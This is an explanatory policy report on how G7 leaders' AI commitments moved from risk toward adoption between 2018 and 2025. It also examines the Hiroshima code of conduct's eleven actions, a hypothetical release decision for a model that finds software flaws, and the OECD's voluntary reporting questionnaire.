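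The leaders promised to protect privacy, enforce privacy law and tell people how AI systems may use their data. They would encourage industry research on safety and ask companies to address bias and misuse when they invested in AI. Their commitments also covered retraining, the role of women in developing AI, and guidance on when a human should intervene in a machine's decisions. On trade, they objected to governments that force companies to hand over technology or disclose source code. They also promoted the use of AI by small and medium-sized companies, which became the main theme seven years later.

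Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix and classed 21 of them as dealing with risks. Eight promoted gender equality. This is the fullest count available, but the numbers depend on how one divides up a text. Kirton treats each separate action as a commitment, so the first of the twelve points counts as five. Kirton wrote the paper for a lunch discussion that Amazon Web Services and two other organisations arranged alongside a G7 ministers' meeting.

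The term "risk" is also used broadly here. All but three of the 24 commitments count as risk, so at least five of the eight on gender must count, although most of those eight concern training, jobs and representation. The leaders wrote nothing about AI systems that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

### The Global Partnership on AI

In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), released the day before the Charlevoix summit opened, the two countries proposed an international panel of AI experts. It would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced the panel's mandate in December 2018.

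By May 2019 Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union had expressed interest in the project, along with India and New Zealand, according to the G7's *Chair's Summary* of a digital ministers' meeting in Paris. The United States held back and was the only G7 member missing from the list. In the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation*, issued that August, the G7 leaders only "acknowledge" the project, by then renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and describe it as a proposal by Canada and France. Kirton finds one AI commitment in that text, to keep exploring ways to share research and best practices.

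American officials had two objections to the group, according to *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), published in WIRED. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer, feared that it "could be too heavy-handed" and hold back development. She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD, whose principles the United States had already endorsed. France's digital minister, Cédric O, told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country".

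The United States changed its mind in May 2020, while it held the G7 presidency. Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer, said GPAI would help to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). According to a Brookings commentary, Washington wanted to shape the body from inside and pressed for close ties to the OECD. The same commentary attributes the change of name to American membership, because the Trump administration disliked the old name's resemblance to that of the climate panel. But the new name was in the Biarritz text nine months before the United States joined, so if the change was a concession, Canada and France made it while they were still trying to persuade the Americans to join.

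Fifteen founding members, including India, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union, launched GPAI in the GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Membership reached 29 within four years, but the work disappointed many of those involved. Brookings blames three faults in the design:

- Two expert centres, in Paris and Montréal, organised all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France were in charge.
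- The founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary. Money was therefore uncertain and staff turnover high. Brookings estimates that such a body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.
- Experts joined in the belief that they would recommend policy. Governments, including the American one, insisted that they produce practical tools and leave policy to officials.

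The OECD's agreement to host the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was due to expire in December 2023, and members spent that year negotiating a replacement, according to an OECD (2024) paper on GPAI's later merger with the OECD's AI work. Science|Business reported that President Macron and Prime Minister Trudeau discussed GPAI privately at the June 2024 G7 summit in Italy. On 3 July, at a ministers' meeting in New Delhi, GPAI and the OECD announced that they would combine their AI work in a 44-country partnership under the GPAI name.

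GPAI's members never asked it to check whether they met a standard, as the Financial Action Task Force does for its members, and more funding would not have changed this.

### From near silence to Hiroshima and Apulia

After Biarritz the leaders almost stopped making promises on AI. In 2020, when they met only online, they made five commitments in total and none on AI. At Cornwall in 2021 they made one on AI, to "rally all partners" around their approach before a GPAI meeting in Paris. At Elmau in Germany the following year they made none on AI, but Kirton lists 23 on other digital matters, so they had evidently not lost interest in technology. GPAI and the OECD were handling AI, which left the leaders little to add.

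Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, brought AI back onto the leaders' agenda. At Hiroshima in May 2023 they made six AI commitments. In one, they told ministers to start the Hiroshima AI process, which produced the code of conduct for developers later that year. Kirton's count gives that instruction the same weight as a promise to encourage dialogue, so the totals are a better guide to how much leaders wrote about AI than to how much they changed.

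| Summit | American president | AI commitments | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Trump | 24 | Privacy, bias, skills |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Trump | 1 | Sharing research |
| Online, 2020 | Trump | 0 | None |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Biden | 1 | Support for GPAI |
| Elmau, 2022 | Biden | 0 | None |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Biden | 6 | Generative AI, standards |
| Apulia, 2024 | Biden | 25 | Rules, work, small firms |
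| Kananaskis, 2025 | Trump | 48 | Adoption, energy |

The Kananaskis figure combines 47 commitments in the leaders' AI statement with one in the chair's summary. Kirton gives 49 for the statement in one place, but his percentages fit 47. His numbered list has 48 entries, one of which he marks as a promise by Canada alone. His published total for all summits is 127, but 22 of those concern quantum technology, so about 105 are on AI. Canada's two summits account for 72 of the AI commitments, or just over two thirds.

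In the Apulia communiqué of June 2024, the G7 leaders promised to "harness the benefits and manage the risks" of AI. They agreed to coordinate the work of their national AI institutes to reach a shared understanding of how to manage risk. They also promised to make their different rules more compatible and to develop a brand, a kind of public label, for companies that report under the Hiroshima code. They asked competition authorities to watch the AI industry and labour ministers to write an action plan on AI at work. They also promised to help small companies adopt the technology, a subject on which the Italian presidency produced a report.

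### Kananaskis: AI for prosperity

In June 2025, the G7 leaders agreed a separate statement on AI at Kananaskis. It was one of six joint statements from the summit, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders sign joint statements on critical minerals, AI* (2025), and by Kirton's count it contained more than a third of the commitments in them. At Apulia the year before, AI had made up about 5 percent of all commitments.

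"AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025) focused on four groups of users. Governments would use AI to improve public services. To support this, Canada would run a "GovAI Grand Challenge" and a network of officials would share what worked. Small companies would get an "AI Adoption Roadmap" offering help with computing power and skills, and practical examples. The energy sector would power data centres and use AI to run its grids. Developing countries would get support for local projects and better access to the technology.

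Kirton marks eight of the 47 commitments as recognising a risk, such as those to privacy in public services, intellectual property and jobs, or the environmental costs of data centres, which the leaders called "negative externalities". None deals specifically with frontier models. At Apulia the leaders had written of "human-centric, safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but their usual phrase was now "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", and the word "safe" appears only in the title of the 2024 plan on AI at work. They presented the Hiroshima process mainly as a way to win customers' trust, and promised to "raise awareness" of the questionnaire that companies answer under it.

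The fall from 21 risk commitments out of 24 to eight out of 47 probably exaggerates the change. Kirton seems to have applied the risk label more broadly for 2018, when it must have covered some promises on training and representation. He does not apply it to the 2025 promise to encourage girls to study science and technology. The roadmap also repeats much of the main statement, so the total counts the blueprint for small firms and the exchange of skilled workers more than once. Even so, the 2018 and 2025 texts clearly differ in purpose.

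In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, RAND Europe analysts Shamir and Khullar (2025) regret that the leaders left out joint research on testing dangerous capabilities, coordinated disclosure by companies and shared intelligence on attacks that use AI. They argue that no member would have lost its competitive advantage through these measures. A lack of warning probably doesn't explain the omission, since the AI company Anthropic had put its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter internal safeguards weeks before the summit. Canada and the United Kingdom did agree at the summit that their AI safety bodies would work together, but that agreement was between the two countries and not part of the joint text.

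### What the ministers delivered

The leaders had asked for a plan on AI and energy by the end of the year, and energy ministers agreed one in Toronto on 31 October. The International Energy Agency had advised Canada on the energy part of the leaders' statement, and its AI research was to support the follow-up, according to the agency's *Canada 2025*. In the plan (G7, 2025), the ministers promised to secure reliable and affordable power for data centres, place the centres where the grid can cope, and share ways of making models use less electricity. They also promised a "worker-first approach that does not replace workforces".

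Kirton counts 21 commitments in the plan and no reference to climate change. The ministers set no targets for energy use or supply, and they repeatedly made their promises subject to "domestic priorities". They offered to identify voluntary initiatives for measuring how much energy AI models use, so the plan does not require developers to publish anything. They also said that data centres and the power systems behind them should have protection against infiltration and cyberattacks. Australia, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the plan.

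Industry and digital ministers finished the work on small firms in Montréal on 9 December. Their main product was the SME AI Adoption Blueprint (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises), which Canada wrote with contributions from the other members and the OECD. In the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), the ministers noted that small firms were adopting AI more slowly than large ones. They recommended cheaper computing power, better data, training, shared purchasing and clearer guidance on the law. They welcomed the blueprint as a resource but did not commit to carrying it out.

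In their wider declaration, the G7 ministers also announced a toolkit for small companies that deploy AI (G7, 2025). They came closest to overseeing advanced systems when they encouraged the OECD to make the reports under the Hiroshima code easier for users to understand.

*Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), contains members' lists of what they were doing to meet the leaders' promises. Some of the largest entries were not new. The United Kingdom listed an action plan from January 2025, five months before the Kananaskis summit. Germany counted more than €3.5 billion invested since 2018. Canada listed C$925.6 million from its 2025 budget, but C$800 million of that was money the government had already set aside. The planned exchange of skilled workers was still at an early stage, with a call for proposals due in 2026 partly to find out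 how many people were interested.

The roadmap may have helped governments compare programmes and defend them at home, but it is much harder to find a programme in these lists that exists because the leaders promised it.

### The refusal in Paris

Four months before Kananaskis, two G7 governments, the United States and the United Kingdom, had declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed it, including China. France hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. It was the third in a series that began with the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

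The Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral institutions and references to diversity, inclusion and the environment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

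The declaration contained few concrete measures of any kind, so strict safety rules cannot have been the obstacle. France had deliberately moved the summit series away from safety and towards investment, and CSIS found that safety had all but disappeared from the official documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The Kananaskis statement covers much of the same ground as the Paris declaration, including the digital divide between countries, AI's effect on jobs and its energy use. The leaders even cited a United Nations agreement, the Global Digital Compact. But they changed the vocabulary, referring to "communities left behind by globalization" where at Charlevoix they had promised to involve "underrepresented populations". They also left out the broader question of how countries should govern AI together, and stressed that cooperation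 was voluntary. These changes were enough for the Americans, but they fit less well with Britain's explanation for rejecting the Paris declaration, since the new text mentioned national security but offered no more clarity on global governance.

### Why adoption replaced risk

Trump's return to the White House explains the new vocabulary well, but it is less convincing as the cause of the wider change, because he was also president in June 2018. He disowned that summit's communiqué, yet Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts him as agreeing to every AI commitment of both 2018 and 2025. His officials already disliked restrictive rules in his first term, and Parker's complaint about GPAI in 2020 was close to Vance's in Paris. American policy limited what the other members could put in a joint text in 2025, but that does not show that they would otherwise have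 written one like Charlevoix's.

Competition with China probably made G7 members keener to agree on AI without determining what they agreed on, since a government that fears a rival has as much reason to want common security rules as faster adoption. It drew the United States into GPAI in 2020. In 2025 Vance warned in Paris that partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as Gizmodo reported, and Kirton believes that concern about China helped bring the members together later that year. However, the leaders did not mention China in the AI statement.

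Worry about growth explains the timing better. The leaders had already promised at Apulia, when Joe Biden was president, to help small firms adopt AI. Macron chose to focus the Paris summit on investment and announced €109 billion in commitments. In 2025 the European Union, whose AI law is the strictest in the group, withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability and considered delaying parts of the law. Shamir and Khullar link this wider turn to rapid technical progress, which left governments competing to profit from AI. Some of these decisions came after Trump's election, so American pressure may have contributed, but the Europeans also had their own economic reasons.

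The change was so pronounced because Canada's government had different aims each time it hosted. Canada produced both the text most focused on risk, in 2018, and the one most focused on adoption, in 2025. In 2018 Trudeau was promoting an expert panel on the effects of AI. By 2025 Carney wanted specific results, and every member could support help for small companies. A host more interested in frontier safety might have persuaded the Americans to accept a paragraph on it, though probably not a strong one.

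The economic motive therefore seems to have influenced the direction more than the change of president did. Washington limited the texts the leaders could agree on, and Canada decided how much of the summit to devote to AI. However, the leaders did not withdraw what they had agreed in 2023, and the Hiroshima code remained the G7's main text on the most advanced systems.

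## What does the Hiroshima AI process ask of AI developers?

The Hiroshima code of conduct lists eleven things that developers of the most advanced AI systems should do, from testing a model before release to protecting personal data. G7 officials wrote it in just over five months in 2023 and finished the wider framework around it a month later. They saved time by borrowing much of the text from promises that American companies had just made and by leaving the hardest decisions to the developers.

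### From mandate to framework

The G7's digital ministers took up the subject shortly before the leaders did. They met in Takasaki, Japan, and attached an action plan to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) of 30 April. The plan was meant to make the members' tools for trustworthy AI work together.

Three weeks later, at Hiroshima, the leaders told ministers to set up a working group with the OECD and GPAI to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use. *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), the Japanese Cabinet Office's record of the summit, reproduces the text. The text contains no request for a code of conduct, and its passages on AI do not mention weapons or cyberattacks. The leaders also recognised that "approaches and policy instruments" might vary across the members, so a common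 law was unlikely from the start.

The OECD began by sending G7 members a questionnaire about the opportunities and risks they saw, according to the abstract of its *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Canada's privacy commissioner later told members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that disinformation came first among the risks and privacy third, with copyright and bias also near the top.

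The G7's digital ministers (2023) first committed to the code in a statement they adopted online on 7 September. They called it one of the most urgent priorities for global society and listed ten principles it might be based on. The first was to take safety measures and "consider societal risks" before releasing a system. None of the ten dealt with training data, because the ministers were still considering what to do about copyright and data protection. Those two subjects later became the eleventh principle.

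That autumn, the officials also narrowed the scope of the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023). An October draft covered "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI". (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) The final version covers only "the most advanced" of these systems.

On 30 October the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed two documents and called on developers to commit to the second. The first, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, contains eleven principles, each with a short explanation. The second, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, turns the same eleven headings into actions and adds detail, such as which dangers to test for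 and what to publish. The leaders also said in their statement that they looked forward to the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, which began two days later.

The Code is mostly more demanding than the Principles, but it is weaker in a couple of places. The Principles say developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while the Code lists transparency as only one of the measures they "could" take. The Principles also tell organisations not to build or release systems in ways that "enable criminal misuse", but the Code replaces "enable" with "promote". The drafters may have wanted a standard that developers could meet, since almost any capable system enables some crime, but the change weakens the restriction considerably.

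The leaders had also asked for a wider package by the end of the year. On 1 December the G7's digital ministers (2023) endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which combines the OECD's stocktaking, the Guiding Principles, the Code and a set of joint projects, including a competition for ideas to counter disinformation. They also extended the Principles to everyone who handles advanced AI, including those who only use it. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* adds a twelfth principle on trustworthy and responsible use. Under this principle, people and organisations should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others, and learn how AI can worsen problems such as disinformation. The leaders acknowledged the Framework in a statement of 6 December, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology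 rules.

### What the drafters borrowed, and what divided them

The Code builds on the OECD AI Principles of 2019, and its preamble shares their general values, such as respect for human rights, fairness and the rule of law. Most of its practical content comes from eight voluntary commitments that seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made to President Biden's administration on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out, along with a promise to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Each commitment has a close counterpart in the Code.

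| Action in the Code | White House commitment | What the G7 added |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess, test for and reduce risks | Red-teaming | Nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, democracy, chain reactions |
| 2. Watch for flaws and misuse after release | Rewards for reporting flaws | Monitoring by the developer |
| 3. Report publicly on each system | Public reports | Risks to human rights |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Information sharing | Reporting to the public |
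| 5. Adopt and disclose risk policies | None | The whole action |
| 6. Secure the system | Protection of model weights | Physical security, servers and datasets |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | Marking of audio and images | Other kinds of content |
| 8. Research risks and ways to reduce them | Research on societal risks | Democratic values, intellectual property |
| 9. Build systems for global challenges | The same | Link to the UN's development goals |
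| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | None of its own | The whole action |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | None of its own | The whole action |

The Code borrows most heavily from the White House text in its list of dangers under action 1. The passage on cyberattacks, including the point that the same abilities can serve defence, changes only a few words of the original. This list is the part of the Code most relevant to frontier models. It did not come from the priorities that members gave the OECD over the summer, when they were more worried about disinformation and copyright, and it is not in the ministers' September statement or the Guiding Principles.

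The G7 did not carry over the threshold in the American companies' commitments. Those commitments applied to models more powerful than any yet released, and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the systems a new model had to surpass. The threshold would have become outdated quickly, but in 2023 anyone could tell whether a new model met it. The G7 never defined "most advanced", so developers have to judge for themselves whether the Code covers them.

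G7 members agreed more easily on the code's text than on its purpose. The European Commission had proposed a binding AI Act in 2021, and Canada's government had proposed a bill in 2022. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* also counts nearly 80 draft bills in the United States. However, Foo (2023), reporting for Reuters, described the American and Japanese governments as more hands-off than the EU, for the sake of economic growth. Věra Jourová, the European Commission's digital chief, said the code would act as a bridge until regulation was in place. Japan had wanted a non-binding framework since 2016, so its officials may have seen the code as an end in itself.

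European ideas about regulation had some influence. CERRE (2023), a Brussels think tank, used a Commission survey that October to recommend that G7 countries adapt the AI Act's "risk-based approach" to generative AI. The Act sorts systems into classes, bans the worst and places most duties on the high-risk ones. The Code uses the phrase throughout but has no such classes. There, it means only that developers should take more care where they see more risk.

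The drafters dealt with the remaining differences in one sentence, stating that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out the actions. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) compared the members' own AI rules with the Code and found them highly interoperable, meaning that a company could follow both without much conflict. This is convenient for a company that sells in all seven countries, but it would be expected because the Code is general enough to be compatible with both a strict AI law and no law at all.

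### The eleven actions

#### Before release

Under Action 1, the longest of the actions, developers should identify, measure and reduce risks throughout development, especially before putting a system on the market. They should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, including red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The tests should run in secure environments and at several points in the system's life. Developers should also keep records of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can trace how a fault arose.

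The Code names seven kinds of risk to test for:

- help with making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks, including finding and exploiting software flaws;
- dangers to health and safety, for example from systems that control machinery or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias, and breaches of privacy law or other laws;
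- threats to democratic values and human rights, including through disinformation;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting as much as an entire city or field of activity.

Developers commit to pay attention to the risks listed in the Code "as appropriate", so a developer that considers a risk irrelevant can skip it. The Code does not specify which tests to run, how long to spend on them or what makes an outside tester independent. Its aim is that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but it does not define "unreasonable".

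The fourth risk is the closest the Code comes to addressing loss of control. A developer should test whether a model can copy itself, but no action requires the developer to be able to shut the model down or to keep a person in charge of what it does. Japan's experts had included "controllability" among their nine draft principles in 2017, but it is not among the Code's eleven actions.

#### After release

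Under action 2, developers should watch for flaws, incidents, new risks and misuse once a system is in use, and act on what they find. The G7 encourages them to keep records of incidents and make it easy for outsiders to report problems, for example by paying for reports. This is sensible because users try things that testers did not think of. But action 2 does not set a monitoring period or specify how serious a problem must be before a developer should restrict or withdraw the system.

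#### Telling others

Under action 3, developers should publish a report on every significant new release, covering how they tested it, what it can and cannot do well, its effects on safety and society, and the results of red-teaming. The reports should be clear enough for customers to use the system properly. Developers decide which releases are significant and what counts as the "meaningful information" that a report should contain. Because action 3 covers only releases, a company that keeps a powerful model for its own use has nothing to publish under it, although it should still test the model under action 1.

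Under Action 4, developers should tell one another, governments, researchers and civil society about test results, security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They should also join or set up bodies that develop common standards and methods. They should inform public authorities "as appropriate", but the Code does not identify an authority, define an incident or set a deadline. Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property, so a company could withhold a test result as a trade secret, and nobody has the job of deciding whether that is reasonable.

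#### Running the company

Under Action 5, developers should have written policies on governance and risk management, with matching procedures and staff training. They should disclose the policies and keep them up to date. Such a policy is the natural place for a frontier developer to state in advance what test result would stop a release, though the Code does not require this.

Action 6, on security, is one of the more specific actions. Developers should protect their buildings, servers, datasets and algorithms, and above all the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies should limit access to the weights, store them in a secure environment, look for insider threats and review their defences regularly. The action calls for "appropriate" security but doesn't specify whether a company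 must be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service or only ordinary criminals. Because it is directed against "unsanctioned release", a developer that deliberately publishes its weights does not breach it.

#### Marking content

Action 7 aims to help people recognise AI-generated content. Where technically feasible, developers should use watermarks (hidden signals in the content) or provenance data to identify the service or model that produced it, but not necessarily the user. They should also try to offer tools for checking whether content came from their system, and the G7 encourages labels or notices that tell people they are dealing with an AI system. The White House commitments had no feasibility condition, but they applied only to audio and visual content. The Code's wording also covers text, which is much harder to mark in a way that survives editing.

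#### Research and good causes

Under action 8, developers should prioritize research that reduces risks and invest in tools for reducing them. The subjects include safety, security, child protection, disinformation and damage to the climate. Under action 9, developers should prioritize systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education. They should also support digital literacy. Neither action sets an amount of money, a share of staff or any other measure, so most large AI companies could have listed existing projects under both when the leaders published the Code.

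#### Standards and data

Action 10 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them in areas such as testing, cybersecurity, watermarking and public reporting. Such standards could eventually make up for much of the vagueness in the other actions. For instance, a recognised standard for cyber tests would let outsiders compare two companies' results. Action 10 does not commission any standard or set a date for one.

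Action 11 is the principle that was missing in September. In it, the G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to limit bias, and suggests methods for keeping systems from revealing confidential information. It also encourages "appropriate safeguards" for privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. The leaders had named copyright as a topic in May, and members had ranked it among their main concerns. But the G7 does not say here whether a developer may train a model on a publisher's books without permission. It only tells organisations to comply with applicable law, which they were already required to do.

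### Releasing a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model that turns out to be very good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software and writing programs to exploit them. A bank could use it to find and repair flaws in its own systems, but a criminal could use it to break into the bank. The company wants to release the model next month.

Action 1 applies most directly. The company should test how well the model can assist cyberattacks, using a secure environment and some outside testers, and record the results. It should then take "appropriate" steps to reduce the risk. For example, it could train the model to refuse requests for attack programs, give software makers time to fix the flaws the model has found, or admit only customers it has vetted. Under action 5, it should handle the decision according to its own risk policy. Under action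 6, it should guard the model's weights closely, because anyone who stole them could remove any safeguards.

Under action 3, the company should publish the red-teaming results on the day of release. It may worry that too much detail would help attackers. The White House commitments allowed for this by limiting disclosure of dangerous capabilities to what was responsible. Action 3 has no such exception, but its wording is loose enough to allow one. Under action 4, the company should tell other developers and the relevant authorities what the model can do, and under action 2, it should watch for misuse after release. Actions 8 and 10 are reasons to fund research on defences and help develop common tests, but they do not affect whether the company should release the model next month. The remaining three actions have little bearing on the case.

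In a hypothetical example, two companies, A and B, have each built a model like this, and each model breaks into 40 of 100 test programs with hidden flaws. Under its risk policy, Company A treats any score above 30 as dangerous, so it gives the model only to selected software makers and security firms for the first six months. Company B set its limit at 60. It adds filters that block obvious requests for attack programs and opens the model to all customers immediately. Both companies brought in outside testers, published the score, informed their governments and set up teams to look for misuse.

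Each company can say that it follows the Code. Company A can cite the preamble, which says organisations should not release systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Company B can cite action 1, which mentions useful defensive applications and says such abilities "might be appropriate to include in a system". It might add that criminals will soon have other models just as good, and that most people who need to repair their software are not on Company A's list. That argument is serious, though it may be wrong, and the Code offers no way to settle it.

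The companies can disagree like this because they choose their own limits. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), a questionnaire on how organisations apply the Code, asks each organisation how it defines or classifies "unreasonable risks", which would be unnecessary if the Code defined them. Several large developers have written their own thresholds, which they can also change. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, for example for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A December 2025 update counted twelve companies with published policies.

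The Code also doesn't require anyone outside the companies to approve the decision. The outside testers, whom the company chooses, can report that the model broke into 40 programs, but the Code gives them no power to delay the release. If Company B is wrong and criminals use its model to shut down a hospital, the Code provides for no fine or other sanction. The ministers planned a website listing the organisations that commit to the Code, but their work plan contains no procedure for removing one. Company B might be sued or prosecuted under national law, but that law would have applied without the Code.

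The Code does set a minimum for developers that take their commitment seriously. If a third company released such a model without testing its cyber abilities, or tested them and published nothing, it could hardly claim to follow actions 1 and 3. Meeting this minimum would give customers and journalists better information than they would otherwise have. But the Code governs how a company prepares its decision about release and barely constrains what it decides.

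More than two years later, the members were still at an early stage of making AI risk assessments comparable. In their G7 declaration of 29 May 2026, the digital ministers said they would "initiate discussions" to improve the "mutual understanding and comparability" of AI risk assessment frameworks. They also recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

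### Was it right to leave so much open?

The drafters had good reasons for avoiding fixed limits. The Code applies to universities and public bodies as well as companies, and to dangers as different as bias and nuclear weapons, so no single limit could cover them all. The technology was also changing so fast that a limit based on the models of 2023 might have been obsolete within a year, and the members described the Code as a "living document" that they would review and update. Testing was immature too. The White House document called the evaluation of safety and capabilities "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a precise limit is of little use if nobody can reliably measure whether a model exceeds it.

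They also saw the Code as a stopgap. It asks developers to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and a voluntary text could be ready years before a law. The ministers wrote in December 2023 that their work showed that "democracies can act quickly". Some developers liked the result. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the Code for extending the White House commitments beyond the United States. The company had made those commitments too, so it had already accepted most of the Code's rules and had less reason to object to them.

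Critics reply that a stopgap does not protect people when a company decides to ignore their rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, sets out its position in *Hiroshima AI Process*. It belongs to the community of organisations that support the process, which it called "critical progress" in June 2025. But it told the G7 leaders that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and asked them to turn the principles into enforceable law. It also wanted clear prohibitions on AI technologies that violate human rights and a duty to terminate systems that escape human control, neither of which the Code contains.

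The case of the two companies supports the critics on one point. If Company B has misjudged the risk, much of the damage will fall on people who never bought its model and had no say in its limit. The company's reputation gives them little protection, because it suffers only after the harm has occurred, and only if somebody traces the attack to the model. Law would not automatically solve this, since legislators would find it just as hard to choose between 30 and 60. But they could give a regulator the power to see the test results and to delay a release while it examined them.

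The arguments for flexibility also explain why the text sets no threshold much better than they explain why it asks for no outside check. The drafters could have let each developer choose its own limit but asked it to publish that limit before testing and to show the results to a reviewer it had not picked. Company B would then have had to defend its limit of 60 before it knew that its model scored 40. The G7 would not have had to settle any scientific question to adopt such a rule, and the rule would have adapted to new models as easily as the present text does.

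Seven governments probably could not have agreed on this in five months, when two of the most important preferred light regulation. The American companies' commitments of July 2023, from which the G7 text borrowed, had the same gap. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that some of these commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The G7 members also left that question for later, promising only to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms".

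## What have companies disclosed under the Hiroshima code?

Organisations that apply the Hiroshima code can describe how they do so in the Reporting Framework, the OECD's public questionnaire. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 under the first version of the questionnaire and 35 under the second. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have each reported twice, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have not reported. First-round answers mostly described policies and procedures and included few test results. The OECD did not check whether these answers were true.

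### How the questionnaire works

The G7's digital ministers took up monitoring the code at Trento in March 2024 and turned to the OECD, which drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, universities and civil society groups. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary from the Italian presidency. They ranged from developers of advanced models to start-ups and firms that audit AI systems. The G7 then planned to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, build an online form and find a brand for participants. The finished version opened on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris AI Action Summit.

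The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, each corresponding to one or more of the code's eleven actions. The three longest sections, with eight questions each, cover identifying risks, managing risks and security, and internal governance and incidents. The other four cover public documentation, labels for AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, has a yes-or-no answer. Respondents answer the rest in their own words and at any length, though many of these questions are about whether a practice exists, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" No question requires a particular test score or the number of incidents in a year.

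An organisation can report under the Hiroshima AI process (HAIP) if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026) by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues. It must also develop or deploy "advanced" AI, which the OECD defines as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The G7 wrote the code for the most advanced systems, so the questionnaire is open to many organisations that the code was not meant for.

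Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that it complies with the code.

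The ministers' 2023 work plan had no procedure for removing an organisation, but the OECD's rules now include one. The OECD may delist a company that goes more than a year without submitting a new report, ignores a request for further information, gives inaccurate answers or acts in a way that is "not in line with its submission". The last two grounds could matter a great deal if the OECD applied them, but it does not verify the answers, so a journalist, a customer or a former employee would probably have to discover the problem first.

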